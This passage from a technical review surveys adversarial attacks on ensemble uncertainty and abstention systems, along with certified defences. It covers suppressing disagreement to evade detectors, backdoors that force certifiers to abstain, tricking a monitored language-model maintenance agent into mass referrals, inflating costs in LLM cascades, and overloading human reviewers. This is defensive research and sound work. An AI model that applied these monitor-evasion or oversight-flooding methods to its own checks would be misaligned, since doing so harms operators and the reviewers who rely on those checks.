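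Other experiments found the opposite. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty, one of which was trained to imitate an ensemble. PGD attacks that aimed only to change the label produced images with about the same uncertainty as the originals. In one case, the network classified an attacked frog as a "deer" or a "bird" with as much certainty as it had classified the original as a frog. Two of the networks detected the weaker FGSM attack more easily. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that three strong attacks lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets. CLIP is a single model, so this result concerns its own uncertainty and not disagreement between ensemble members.

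A likely explanation is how far the attack goes. Ledda and colleagues observed that uncertainty first rises, while the label is changing, and then falls as the wrong class's score rises above the others. An attack that stops at the first wrong label leaves the image near the decision boundary, where members are likely to disagree. If the attack continues, the members may come to agree on the wrong class. A defender who tests a disagreement-based alarm only with attacks that stop early will therefore overestimate how well it works.

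### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An adaptive attacker deliberately suppresses disagreement. In an early case that Ledda and colleagues recount, a detector used the variance under dropout to catch 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also reduced this variance. It evaded the detector 98% of the time, though with notably large changes to the images. *Learning to Verify* (2026) treats testing against such attacks as a requirement for any detector.

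Ledda and colleagues compared three overconfidence attacks, which lower a system's reported uncertainty. Here δ is a change within the perturbation limit:

$$\text{Minimum variance:}\quad \min_\delta\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big\lVert p_m(x+\delta) - \bar p(x+\delta)\big\rVert_2^2$$

$$\text{Auto-target:}\quad \min_\delta\; -\log \bar p_c(x+\delta), \quad c = \text{the most likely wrong class}$$

$$\text{Stabilising:}\quad \min_\delta\; -\log \bar p_k(x+\delta), \quad k = \text{the most likely class, right or wrong}$$

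The minimum-variance attack makes the members' probabilities as similar as possible. The other two raise the average probability of one class, which indirectly forces the members to agree. If that average is μ, the variance of the members' probabilities for the class cannot exceed μ(1 − μ). At an average of 0.99, the limit is 0.0099, far below the variance of 0.135 for the split ensemble in the earlier example.

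On that split ensemble, the minimum-variance attack could succeed by moving all five members' predictions to 0.6 for "horse", which would leave the entropy at 0.97. The stabilising attack would push all five towards 1 for "horse", removing both the disagreement and the entropy. The auto-target attack would have to move the average across the decision boundary to "airplane". This would take more steps or a larger change to the picture, but it would also make the answer wrong if the picture shows a horse.

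### The 2023 comparison

Ledda and colleagues tested the three attacks on CIFAR-10 with networks of three sizes. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, applied either from the start of training or only afterwards, with ensembles of five separately trained networks. The attacks used 150 steps of PGD with L∞ limits from 1/255 to 8/255. On the dropout networks, each step averaged over 30 random versions of the network, and the final measurement used 100.

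The stabilising attack generally lowered uncertainty the most. Neither this attack nor the minimum-variance attack reduced accuracy, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed them. At a limit of 8/255, the variance of the deep ensembles fell to about 10⁻⁶, while that of the networks trained with dropout fell to about 10⁻⁴, from a similar starting level. Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find that deep ensembles, which are known for good uncertainty estimates on ordinary data, were the least robust method they tested.

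A variance of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a spread of about one percentage point between predictions, so a practical alarm probably wouldn't go off for dropout either. Part of the difference may also come from the attack, which can compute exact gradients for five fixed networks but can only sample the gradients of a dropout network. Taking more samples per step might narrow the gap, as averaging over the randomness did against Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

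The weakness may also come from the ensembles themselves. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) found little diversity in the pixels that members of a deep ensemble relied on for digits and other characters. If the members respond to the same features, a change that strengthens those features can make them all agree. Ledda and colleagues, who tested only ensembles of five, suggest that larger ones might resist better but would need more computation.

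In a second experiment, the networks had to reject unfamiliar images. The test set combined 600 images from CIFAR-10, the dataset the networks had trained on, with 900 from the classes of CIFAR-100. Without an attack, all the methods told the two groups apart reasonably well. As the attack on the unfamiliar images grew stronger, the systems began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. An alarm that does this is worse than none, because it sends ordinary inputs to the fallback and lets the attacked ones through.

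Ledda and colleagues also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Such a network is normally uncertain along the edges of objects, where the label changes abruptly, and the minimum-variance attack could not fully remove this uncertainty. A different attack pushed every pixel towards the most common label, usually "background". This lowered uncertainty across the whole image, and the network was most certain when its output contained no objects.

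### Evidence since then

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) confirmed the weakness in a different type of model, a small Bayesian network, which treats its weights as uncertain and averages over many possible values. After training on digits, the network's predictions had much higher entropy for letters than for digits. Attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5 nearly removed the difference. When the network answered only where its entropy was lowest, which should have left mainly digits, accuracy dropped sharply at every cut-off. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder than raising the entropy of digits. For an ensemble with an alarm, this would make it easier to cause a false alarm than to suppress a real one.

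Adversarial training offers some protection. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers and measured the range of entropy that an attacker could reach from each image. They argue that such models are harder to make overconfident because they start out less confident. In their two-class analysis, if the true probability of a class is z and β is the strength of the attack during training, the model learns to predict

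$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the prediction is 0.74, which leaves the attacker further from near-certainty. The formula assumes unlimited training data and training that reaches equilibrium.

In a further test, six of these classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10, had to recognise images from similar but new classes by their higher entropy. Before the attack, a new image had higher entropy than a familiar one in 82% to 84% of random pairs. When the new images were attacked at a limit of 8/255, this fell to 64% to 68% for five classifiers and 35% for the sixth (chance is 50%). Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues emphasise that most models kept some ability to detect new classes, whereas undefended models lose it completely. All 23 models were single networks, so the study did not measure disagreement. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an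 adversarially trained model was less accurate than an undefended one under attacks on entropy at every strength tested, even though it was nominally robust to standard attacks.

In some recent tests, attackers who tried to restore agreement gained little. *AdROD* (2026) is a defence for self-driving cars that generates an ensemble of object detectors. The attacker prints a patch that hides an object from the detectors. Adding a penalty for variance between the detectors did not improve the patch against the ensemble, and a large penalty made it worse at hiding the object even from the original detector. This supports the idea that fooling an ensemble's members can conflict with keeping them in agreement. But optimising the patch on more of the generated detectors also weakened the attack. More information should not hurt an attacker, so the optimisation may have failed, perhaps because the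 detectors' gradients cancelled out.

*USAD* (2026) combines measures of overall spread and of how unstable the model's output is around each input. Attacks designed to evade the detector could suppress the spread, but it was harder for them to reduce the instability while still fooling the classifier. With batches of only ten images, the detector still caught 81.8% of those attacked this way. Its verdict applies to the whole batch, so it cannot identify which individual input to reject.

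## Attacks that create disagreement and overload the fallback

An attacker can also benefit from making the models disagree. Each time the ensemble abstains, the fallback has to handle the input, so an attacker who causes enough abstentions can make the system useless without producing any wrong answers. Depending on the fallback, the system may stop answering, cost far more to run, or send people more cases than they can review.

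### What an attacker gains from hesitation

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe the effect of abstention with two formulas:

$$u_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

Here a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains, u is average usefulness, such as accuracy, and c is the average cost per input. The first formula matters most when the fallback is cheap but less accurate, such as a simple set of rules, and the second when the fallback is accurate but expensive. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. If human review also costs a thousand times as much, the average cost per input is 11 times the model's cost when 1% of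 inputs go to review, and 961 times when 96% do.

One of their examples is an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends unclear cases to reviewers. An attacker who hides suitable code in a popular software library can make many harmless apps unclear, which delays updates for everyone. In their study of adversarially trained classifiers, Ledda and colleagues describe a hospital system that judges whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who raises the system's uncertainty on all patients could make the hospital order unnecessary tests.

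### Underconfidence attacks

To raise a system's uncertainty in an underconfidence attack, Ledda and colleagues look for the change δ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_k(x+\delta)$$

Here C is the number of classes and p_k is the probability that the system gives class k. The quantity is smallest when all classes are equally likely, which is also when entropy is highest.

An attack that forces an abstention can need a smaller change to the input than one that causes a misclassification, because the input only has to reach the abstention threshold, not the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class system gives "horse" a probability of 0.98 and abstains below 0.90. The two logits differ by 3.89 at a probability of 0.98, by 2.20 at 0.90 and by 0 at the decision boundary. If the difference falls in proportion to the size of the change, the attacker can force an abstention with about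 43% of the change needed for a wrong label.

An attacker trying to trigger an ensemble's alarm has to choose an objective that matches what the alarm measures. If an attack moves all five members to a probability of 0.5 for "horse", the entropy of their average reaches its maximum of 1 bit, but their disagreement D is 0, so an alarm based on D would not go off. To trigger that alarm, the attacker has to make the members disagree, for example by leaving three at 0.9 and moving two to 0.1, which gives a D of 0.51. If the ensemble counts votes, the attacker has to change enough votes to break the quorum, which is easier when the quorum is stricter.

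Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training should help against underconfidence attacks. In a two-class problem, entropy peaks at the decision boundary, and adversarial training makes it harder to push an input that far. But depending on the operator's confidence threshold, the system may abstain well before an input reaches the boundary. Adversarially trained models are also less confident to begin with, so their predictions start closer to any fixed threshold. Unless the operator lowers the threshold to match, the defence could increase abstentions even without an attack.

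### Reversing the order of confidence

An attacker can also waste reviews without increasing their number. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) present ACE, short for Attack on Confidence Estimation, which makes a system less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. It works as follows:

1. Compute how each pixel affects the system's confidence in its current label.
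2. If the label is correct, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If the label is wrong, move every pixel in the direction that raises it.
3. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again from the original image, up to a set number of times.
4. If no attempt keeps the label, leave the image as it was.

The labels stay the same, so accuracy does too, and an operator who monitors only accuracy sees nothing unusual. But the ranking by confidence, which decides what goes to review, gets worse.

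A risk-coverage curve measures the quality of this ranking. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage, and the curve plots selective risk at each level of coverage. Galil and El-Yaniv show a CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong about 5% of the time when it answers every input, but only about 0.5% of the time when it answers just the 80% of images on which it is most confident. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

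Suppose a system labels ten images and gets two wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. The AURC is 0.031 if the two mistakes have the lowest confidence and 0.486 if they have the highest.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on ensembles of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, with full access to the members. The AURC was:

| Members | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
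| 3 | 0.065 | 0.177 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |

The five-member ensemble's accuracy stayed at 77.61% throughout. At that accuracy, the worst possible AURC is about 0.56, which occurs when every mistake is ranked above every correct answer, so the stronger attack almost completely reversed the ranking. Larger ensembles resisted better, especially at the smaller limit, but even ten members gave little protection at the larger limit.

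Because ACE halves ε when a label changes, the average change to the five-member ensemble's images at the larger limit was only 0.0033 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one step in an ordinary 256-level image file. Rounding would erase changes at the smaller limit of 0.0005, which is about an eighth of a step, so those results apply only to an attacker who can change the pixel values after the system has loaded the image.

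An attacker without access to the ensemble's members can craft attacks on surrogate networks instead. At a limit of 0.005, attacks crafted on other ResNet-50 networks raised the AURC of the five-member ensemble to 0.279, and attacks crafted on three different architectures raised it to 0.182. When Monte Carlo dropout used variance as the warning signal, attacking the network's ordinary confidence was more effective than attacking the variance directly. In one network, the AURC was 0.624 for the attack on confidence and 0.453 for the attack on variance. A defender who tests only attacks on the monitored signal can therefore miss a stronger attack.

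ACE requires the attacker to know which answers are right, or to have another model that predicts them well. Some attackers need neither. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of someone who wants to bankrupt a lender and so raises the system's confidence in every approval and lowers it in every refusal.

They also found that adversarial training gave no significant protection, which seems to contradict Ledda and colleagues. The figures behind this finding are more mixed. At ε = 0.0005, the AURC was 0.145 for an adversarially trained network and 0.292 for its ordinary counterpart, but at ε = 0.005, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse. They tested only one such network, from a method intended to improve ordinary image recognition, so the result is weak evidence about models trained for robustness.

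### Backdoors that make a certifier abstain

Lorenz and colleagues studied systems that check each prediction with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to the input within a set limit would alter the label. The certifiers they attacked compute a range for each logit under all permitted changes. If the lowest possible value for the predicted class is above the highest possible value for every other class, the system returns the label with a certificate; otherwise, it abstains.

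An attacker cannot make a sound certifier prove something false, but can make the proof fail. Lorenz and colleagues did so by planting a backdoor during training, which makes the model behave differently when an input contains a particular trigger. Their trigger was a 4 × 4 pixel white square in the corner of the image. In the indirect attack, the attacker adds pictures with the trigger and random labels to the training data. The model cannot learn a stable answer for such pictures, so the ranges for different classes overlap and the certifier fails. In the direct attack, the attacker controls the whole training process and can optimise for overlapping ranges whenever the trigger is present.

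| Attack | Perturbation limit | Certified without a backdoor | Certified with a backdoor and the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% poisoned data, digits | 0.02 | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| 1% poisoned data, traffic signs | 0.005 | 83.0% | 40.8% |
| Attacker controls training, digits | 0.05 | 94.8% | 0.0% |

The last row shows the largest fall, 95 percentage points. The paper's abstract attributes a fall of this size to 1% poisoned data, but its tables show one only for the direct attack. Poisoning alone was still very effective, though its results varied. Another experiment with the same settings as the first row left 15.6% of the digits certified. In each case, the backdoored model did about as well as a clean one on pictures without the trigger, so an ordinary evaluation before deployment would probably not expose it.

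Training for provable robustness stopped the forced abstentions in some cases, but the result was worse. At a limit of 0.05, the certifier still approved 93.6% of the triggered digits after poisoning. But the provably trained models labelled only 8.8% of triggered digits correctly, averaged over all the limits tested. A certificate guarantees only that a label is stable, so the system would have returned wrong labels with certificates.

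Three existing defences against backdoors did not solve the problem. Two detectors found nothing, because they look for a bias towards one class and this attack has no target class. The third defence, which removes the least active neurons, helped a little. After it removed three quarters of the neurons in one layer, the certifier approved 38.0% of triggered digits and 90.8% of clean ones.

### Forced abstention in a maintenance agent

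*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured forced abstention in a language-model agent that plans maintenance for jet engines. A separate network estimates each engine's remaining life from simulated sensor readings, and a monitor checks the estimate before the agent acts on it. Remaining life cannot rise, and it can fall by at most one flight cycle for each cycle flown. If a new estimate departs too far from what the engine's history allows, the monitor stops the agent and refers the case to a human planner.

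On clean data, the monitor referred 2.7% of cases to a planner. Arunkumar and colleagues then changed the sensor readings to trigger the monitor, which made the agent abstain on 96.1% of queries. The agent made no wrong decisions in those cases, but it did almost no work. At an assumed $45 for half an hour of a planner's time, the referrals cost an average of $43 per decision.

The monitor reacts to estimates that are too low as well as too high, so an attacker who only wants the agent to abstain can push the estimate in whichever direction is easier. In a related test, attacks could typically lower the estimate by 67 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. An attacker who wants the agent to ignore a failing engine, however, has to raise the estimate.

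Neither this system nor the certifiers are voting ensembles. The maintenance system averages three networks to estimate remaining life, but the networks do not vote and the monitor does not compare them. The 96.1% figure therefore does not predict how often an attacker could break a quorum, which depends on how many votes a single change can move. Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated their monitor to refer at most 5% of an average clean engine's cases, but this guarantee did not protect against hostile inputs. Relying on a low abstention rate measured on clean inputs is also dangerous for a voting ensemble, which needs a separate limit on abstention under attack.

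Poisoning could plausibly work against ensembles too. If every member trains on the same pictures with random labels, the members may give scattered answers when the trigger appears, leaving the ensemble without a quorum. Lorenz and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing who receives a case

Some learning-to-defer systems can refer a case to any of several experts. A component called the rejector scores the main model and each expert on every case, and sends the case to whichever has the highest score. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked the rejector rather than the model or the experts. An untargeted attack diverts the case from the best choice to any other, and a targeted attack sends it to an expert the attacker has picked. For example, if a specialist receives a fee per case, an accomplice could steer patients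 to that specialist and share the income.

Montreuil and colleagues also propose a training method, SARD, that makes the rejector's choice more stable. Leaving out a scaling constant, its loss for each possible recipient j is

$$L(r,x,j) + \nu \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon}\big\lVert \Delta_r(x',j)-\Delta_r(x,j)\big\rVert_2$$

L is the ordinary loss for the rejector r, Δ_r lists the differences between j's score and the others', and ν sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows with the largest shift in these differences that an attacker could cause. On CIFAR-100, with a main model and three simulated experts, one of them weak, the system's accuracy was:

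| Training | No attack | Untargeted attack | Steered to the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

SARD lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.8 percentage points. It caused no measurable loss on a house-price task and a loss of half a point on an object-detection task. The attacks used to test SARD came from the same paper, so stronger ones might reduce its benefit.

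The experiments measured only the quality of the answers and set no limit on how many cases an expert could take. Real experts have limited time, so steering cases to a good expert can also do harm, because the attacker can take up all of that person's time while the others have nothing to do.

### Slowing a system down

When the fallback is a larger model, as it often is, the attack increases computation and delays. A similar attack can work on a single network. An early-exit network has small classifiers on its intermediate layers and stops at the first one that is confident enough, so easy images take less computation. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, scored how well such networks use their exits. The score, called efficacy, is close to 1 if most images leave very early and 0 if none do.

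Ordinary attacks often made the networks faster. One PGD variant reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-56 network from 87% to 1% but raised its efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82, because the early classifiers were confident in wrong answers. To slow a network down, Hong and colleagues used an attack called DeepSloth, which pushes every early classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\sum_{i<K} L\big(F_i(x+\delta),\,\bar y\big)$$

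F_i is the output of the classifier at exit i, K is the number of exits, and ȳ gives every class the same probability. This attack makes all the early classifiers underconfident at once. At a limit of 0.03, it reduced efficacy by 90% to 100%. When a small device ran the first layers and a remote server ran the rest, the attack made answers take 1.5 to 5 times as long, partly because nearly every image had to be sent to the server. A single change applied to many images was weaker, reducing efficacy by 5% to 45%. Adversarial training gave only limited protection.

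A model cascade applies the same idea to separate models. A cheap language model answers first, and a decision module sends the query to a more expensive model if it rates the answer as poor. Some cascades instead sample the cheap model several times and escalate when its answers disagree, so disagreement directly raises costs. One early cascade cut costs by up to 98.3%. An attacker who made a system with that saving escalate every query would multiply its costs by about 59.

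The attack in *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) adds text to a query and optimises that text against the cheap model and the decision module in turn. Attacking only one of them often fails, because the other can compensate for the error. In the worst cases, the attack raised token costs by 148.9% and running time by 108.9%, or lowered accuracy by 84.6%. Another version raised costs and lowered accuracy with the same text. Sun and colleagues note that forced escalation on a large scale can amount to a denial-of-service attack, because other users share the expensive model.

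Unlike a cascade, a router chooses a model before any model has answered. *RerouteGuard* (2026) tested attacks meant to make four routers send queries to the expensive model. The more often the attacks succeeded, the higher the system scored on benchmarks, since the expensive model gives better answers. An operator who monitored only answer quality would see an improvement.

### From deferrals to a backlog

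When people are the fallback, a small amount of hostile traffic can overwhelm them. Suppose a system handles 10,000 ordinary inputs a day and defers 1% of them, or 100, to reviewers who can handle 150. An attacker adds 500 inputs a day, and the system defers 96% of those, the rate in the maintenance study. The reviewers now receive another 480 cases, 580 in total, so the backlog grows by 430 cases a day.

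Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, describe such a queue with the formula

$$B_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; B_t + A_t - C_t\}$$

where B_t is the backlog at the start of period t, A_t is the number of new deferrals and C_t is the number of cases that the reviewers can handle. Applying it to other amounts of hostile traffic gives:

| Hostile inputs per day | Reviews needed per day | Growth in backlog per day | Backlog after a week |
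|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 148 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 196 | 46 | 322 |
| 500 | 580 | 430 | 3,010 |

The attacker needs only 53 hostile inputs a day, about half a percent of traffic, to exceed the reviewers' capacity. Fewer inputs waste the reviewers' time but cause no lasting backlog.

The damage also outlasts the attack. After a week of 500 hostile inputs a day, a new case has to wait about 20 days if the reviewers work in order of arrival. Once the attack stops, the backlog shrinks by only 50 cases a day, so clearing it takes 60 days. During the attack, only 100 of every 580 new cases are genuine, so reviewers who pick cases at random from each day's arrivals reach about 26 genuine ones a day instead of 100.

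### What the replies cost

The main reply to concerns about forced abstention is that it is "loud", as Arunkumar and colleagues put it. It alerts the operator that something is wrong, whereas a hidden attack on the decision can go unnoticed. They suggest an alarm that goes off when the deferral rate rises well above normal, though they did not test one. In the overload example, if ordinary deferrals are independent, their daily number has a standard deviation of about 10. An alarm set at 130 a day would rarely go off by chance, and it would catch the attack before the reviewers reached capacity.

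Real referral rates are less steady. In the maintenance study, the monitor referred 2.7% of all clean cases but 8% of clean cases from engines that had begun to wear out. If the normal number of referrals can triple for harmless reasons, a limit of 130 would cause many false alarms, while a limit above 300 would let an attacker add hundreds of hostile inputs on an ordinary day. A rate alarm also doesn't identify the hostile inputs or clear the queue. It may miss ACE, because a system that always reviews its least confident 1% sends the same number of cases to review during the attack, even though they are the wrong cases.

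Quotas on each account can limit the damage. If each account can have at most five cases reviewed a day, an attacker who sends 500 inputs from ten accounts causes only 50 reviews, and the total stays at the reviewers' capacity of 150. With 100 accounts, the same attacker can send five inputs from each and stay within the quota, while an honest user with many unusual cases may exceed it. Using more accounts does not get around a quota on total reviews, but the system then needs another way to handle the cases above that quota.

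One option is to accept the model's answer when reviewers are busy. Saketos and colleagues derive the best policy when waiting has a cost and no attacker is present. The system defers a case only if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of one more review, including the extra delay to other cases. In a simple version of their model, where the reviewers finish one case per period with probability μ and each waiting case costs h per period, adding a case to a backlog of b raises the expected cost of clearing the queue by

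$$\frac{h(b+1)}{\mu}$$

Suppose a review costs $5, h is $0.10 and μ is 0.5. A wrong answer costs $100, and the model is right 90% of the time at this level of confidence, so accepting its answer has an expected cost of $10. Counting only the cost of clearing the present queue, the system defers the case if fewer than 24 others are waiting, and otherwise accepts the model's answer. An attacker could therefore fill the queue, then submit an input that a reviewer would have caught. Saketos and colleagues also assume a maximum queue length, so the system has to accept every answer when the queue is full. This policy is efficient for honest traffic, but it lets an attacker who makes reviewers unavailable also compromise the integrity of the system's answers.

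Robust deferral training such as SARD makes it harder for an attacker to steer cases, but it reduced clean accuracy by 0 to 5.8 percentage points in the published tests. It also adds no review capacity. A less sensitive alarm would also reduce forced abstentions, but it would let more wrong answers through.

A safe default avoids the queue for human review. For example, a login system can refuse access when it is unsure, and a car can stop. In the overload example, a default would handle all 580 cases without any reviewers, but it would also refuse about 100 honest users a day. A default is a poor choice if the attacker can alter other people's inputs, since a sticker on a traffic sign could then stop every car that passes. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback has to handle the system's full load, not only the occasional difficult case. Human review of all 10,500 inputs in the example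 would take 70 times the present capacity. A mixed design needs fewer reviewers, because the default handles most abstentions and people review only the cases where a wrong refusal would do serious harm. The attacker's best target is then the rule that decides which cases are serious.

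## What can be proved about voting with abstention

Most robustness figures for ensembles come from attacks that failed, so a stronger attack can lower them. For some voting systems, researchers can instead prove that no attack below a certain size changes a given answer. This proof, called a certificate, requires a limit on how far an attack of a given size can shift the votes.

### One training example, one vote

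*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains this limit by splitting the training data. A hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts based only on the example's content, so an attacker cannot move an example to another part by adding or removing others. One member trains on each part, and the class with the most votes wins. Adding or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

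If n_c members vote for the winning class c, the answer withstands

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}\{c' < c\}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisoned examples. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the indicator adds a vote to any rival that would win a tie. Suppose 900 members vote 600 to 300. After 150 changed votes, both classes have 450. The answer therefore withstands 150 poisoned examples if the leading class wins ties, and 149 if it does not. "Poisoned" here means added or removed. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, because the new version may land in a different part, so a certificate of 150 covers only 75 altered examples.

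The proof treats any member whose data the attacker has touched as completely under the attacker's control, which probably overstates what one bad example can do. It does not assume that members fail independently, but it does require them to be trained separately. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who tampers with something they share, such as a pretrained network. It does cover backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, as long as the attacker has to poison training data to plant them.

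The price is accuracy, because each member sees only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the largest number of poisoned examples at which the ensemble still had a correct, certified answer for half of the test images:

| Dataset | Members | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
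| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of members, so large certificates need many members. Adding members helped a little on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it made the members so much worse that the certificates shrank. Even the best CIFAR-10 result covers only nine examples in a training set of 50,000.

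Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only the labels. Each member can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 members trained this way on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half of the test images it was certified to withstand 392 changed labels. A later method, in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), enlarges certificates by training several members on each part of the data.

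### Adding a quorum

Suppose the same 900 members need a quorum of 550. If the leading class has 600 votes, it still has 550 after an attacker changes 50 of them, and the ensemble still answers. The 51st change forces it to abstain. To produce a wrong answer, the attacker has to raise the rival from 300 votes to 550, which takes 250 changes.

| Rule | Certain to give the original answer | Certain not to give a wrong one |
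|---|---|---|
| Most votes wins | up to 149 or 150 changes | up to 149 or 150 changes |
| Quorum of 550 | up to 50 changes | up to 249 changes |

The quorum increases the guarantee against wrong answers by two thirds and reduces the guarantee of getting an answer by two thirds. A single certified number is therefore ambiguous for an ensemble that can abstain. Someone who reads that the system "withstands 249 poisoned examples" may not realise that 51 could be enough to make it abstain.

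Certificates for generated text must also distinguish between changing the output at all and producing something harmful. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, call resistance to any change "stability" and resistance to a particular harmful output "validity". Suppose 100 language models vote on the next word, with 50 votes for A, 40 for B and 10 for a harmful word C. An attacker can make B win by changing five or six votes, depending on the tie rule. Making C win takes at least 24 changes: ten votes from A, then seven each from A and B, which leaves A and B with 33 votes each and C with 34.

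Each word also depends on the ones before it. If an attacker changes an early word, the members vote on the later ones in a different context, and certificates computed for the original context no longer apply. Ghitu and Wicker therefore derive certificates for whole sequences. They could certify the validity of an agent's tool calls with up to 0.5% of the training data poisoned. Splitting the data also reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is speed, because many models have to run for each word.

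### Votes over noisy copies

Splitting the training data gives no protection against an attacker who alters the input, since all the members receive the same altered input. Randomised smoothing covers this case by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input, all classified by one network. In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the noise η in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the smoothed classifier gives the class that the network f chooses most often:

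$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote shares cannot change much. Let p_A be the leading class's share and p_B the highest share of any other class. The answer then stays the same for every change with an L2 size below

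$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With a σ of 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about the network, and no larger radius can follow from the vote shares alone.

A system can only estimate these shares from a sample. It compares the two leading classes and abstains unless the lead is too large to be plausibly due to chance. With a permitted error probability of 0.1%, it answers if 100 copies split 70 to 30 and abstains if they split 60 to 40. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, with a σ of 0.25, the system abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Computing a radius takes a larger sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds. For changes of L2 size up to 0.5, their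 best classifier was correct and certified on 49% of images. For changes up to 3, the figure was 12%. An L2 size of 1 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps on the 255-step scale.

The certificate protects the answer of an ideal smoothed classifier, but a real one can still abstain. In the example with a radius of 0.64, a change of size 0.5 can reduce the leading class's share from 90% to 61%. The theorem guarantees that the class keeps its majority, but a sample of 100 copies will usually be too evenly split to give an answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force abstentions inside the certified radius. They suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the lead stays above some margin. Larger samples also help, since 10,000 copies easily distinguish 61% from a half, but each answer then takes 100 times as much computation.

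Abstentions can also largely determine the results when there is no attacker. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared noise of equal strength in every direction with noise shaped to the expected attacks. On one dataset, the system abstained on 44–68% of inputs with the equal-strength noise and on 8–14% with the shaped noise. This gap explained most of the difference in certified accuracy. *Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that leaving abstentions out of the count would overstate the guarantee.

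A certified answer can still be wrong, as with the backdoored digit classifiers, and the certificate applies only to the kind of change it was derived for. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the image in a prompt but not the text. Because the vote is a sample, the certificate itself also has a small chance of being false. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a competing method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses. Still, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) judged that smoothing scales to larger datasets and models than the alternatives do, and certifies more accurately.

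### Consensus sampling

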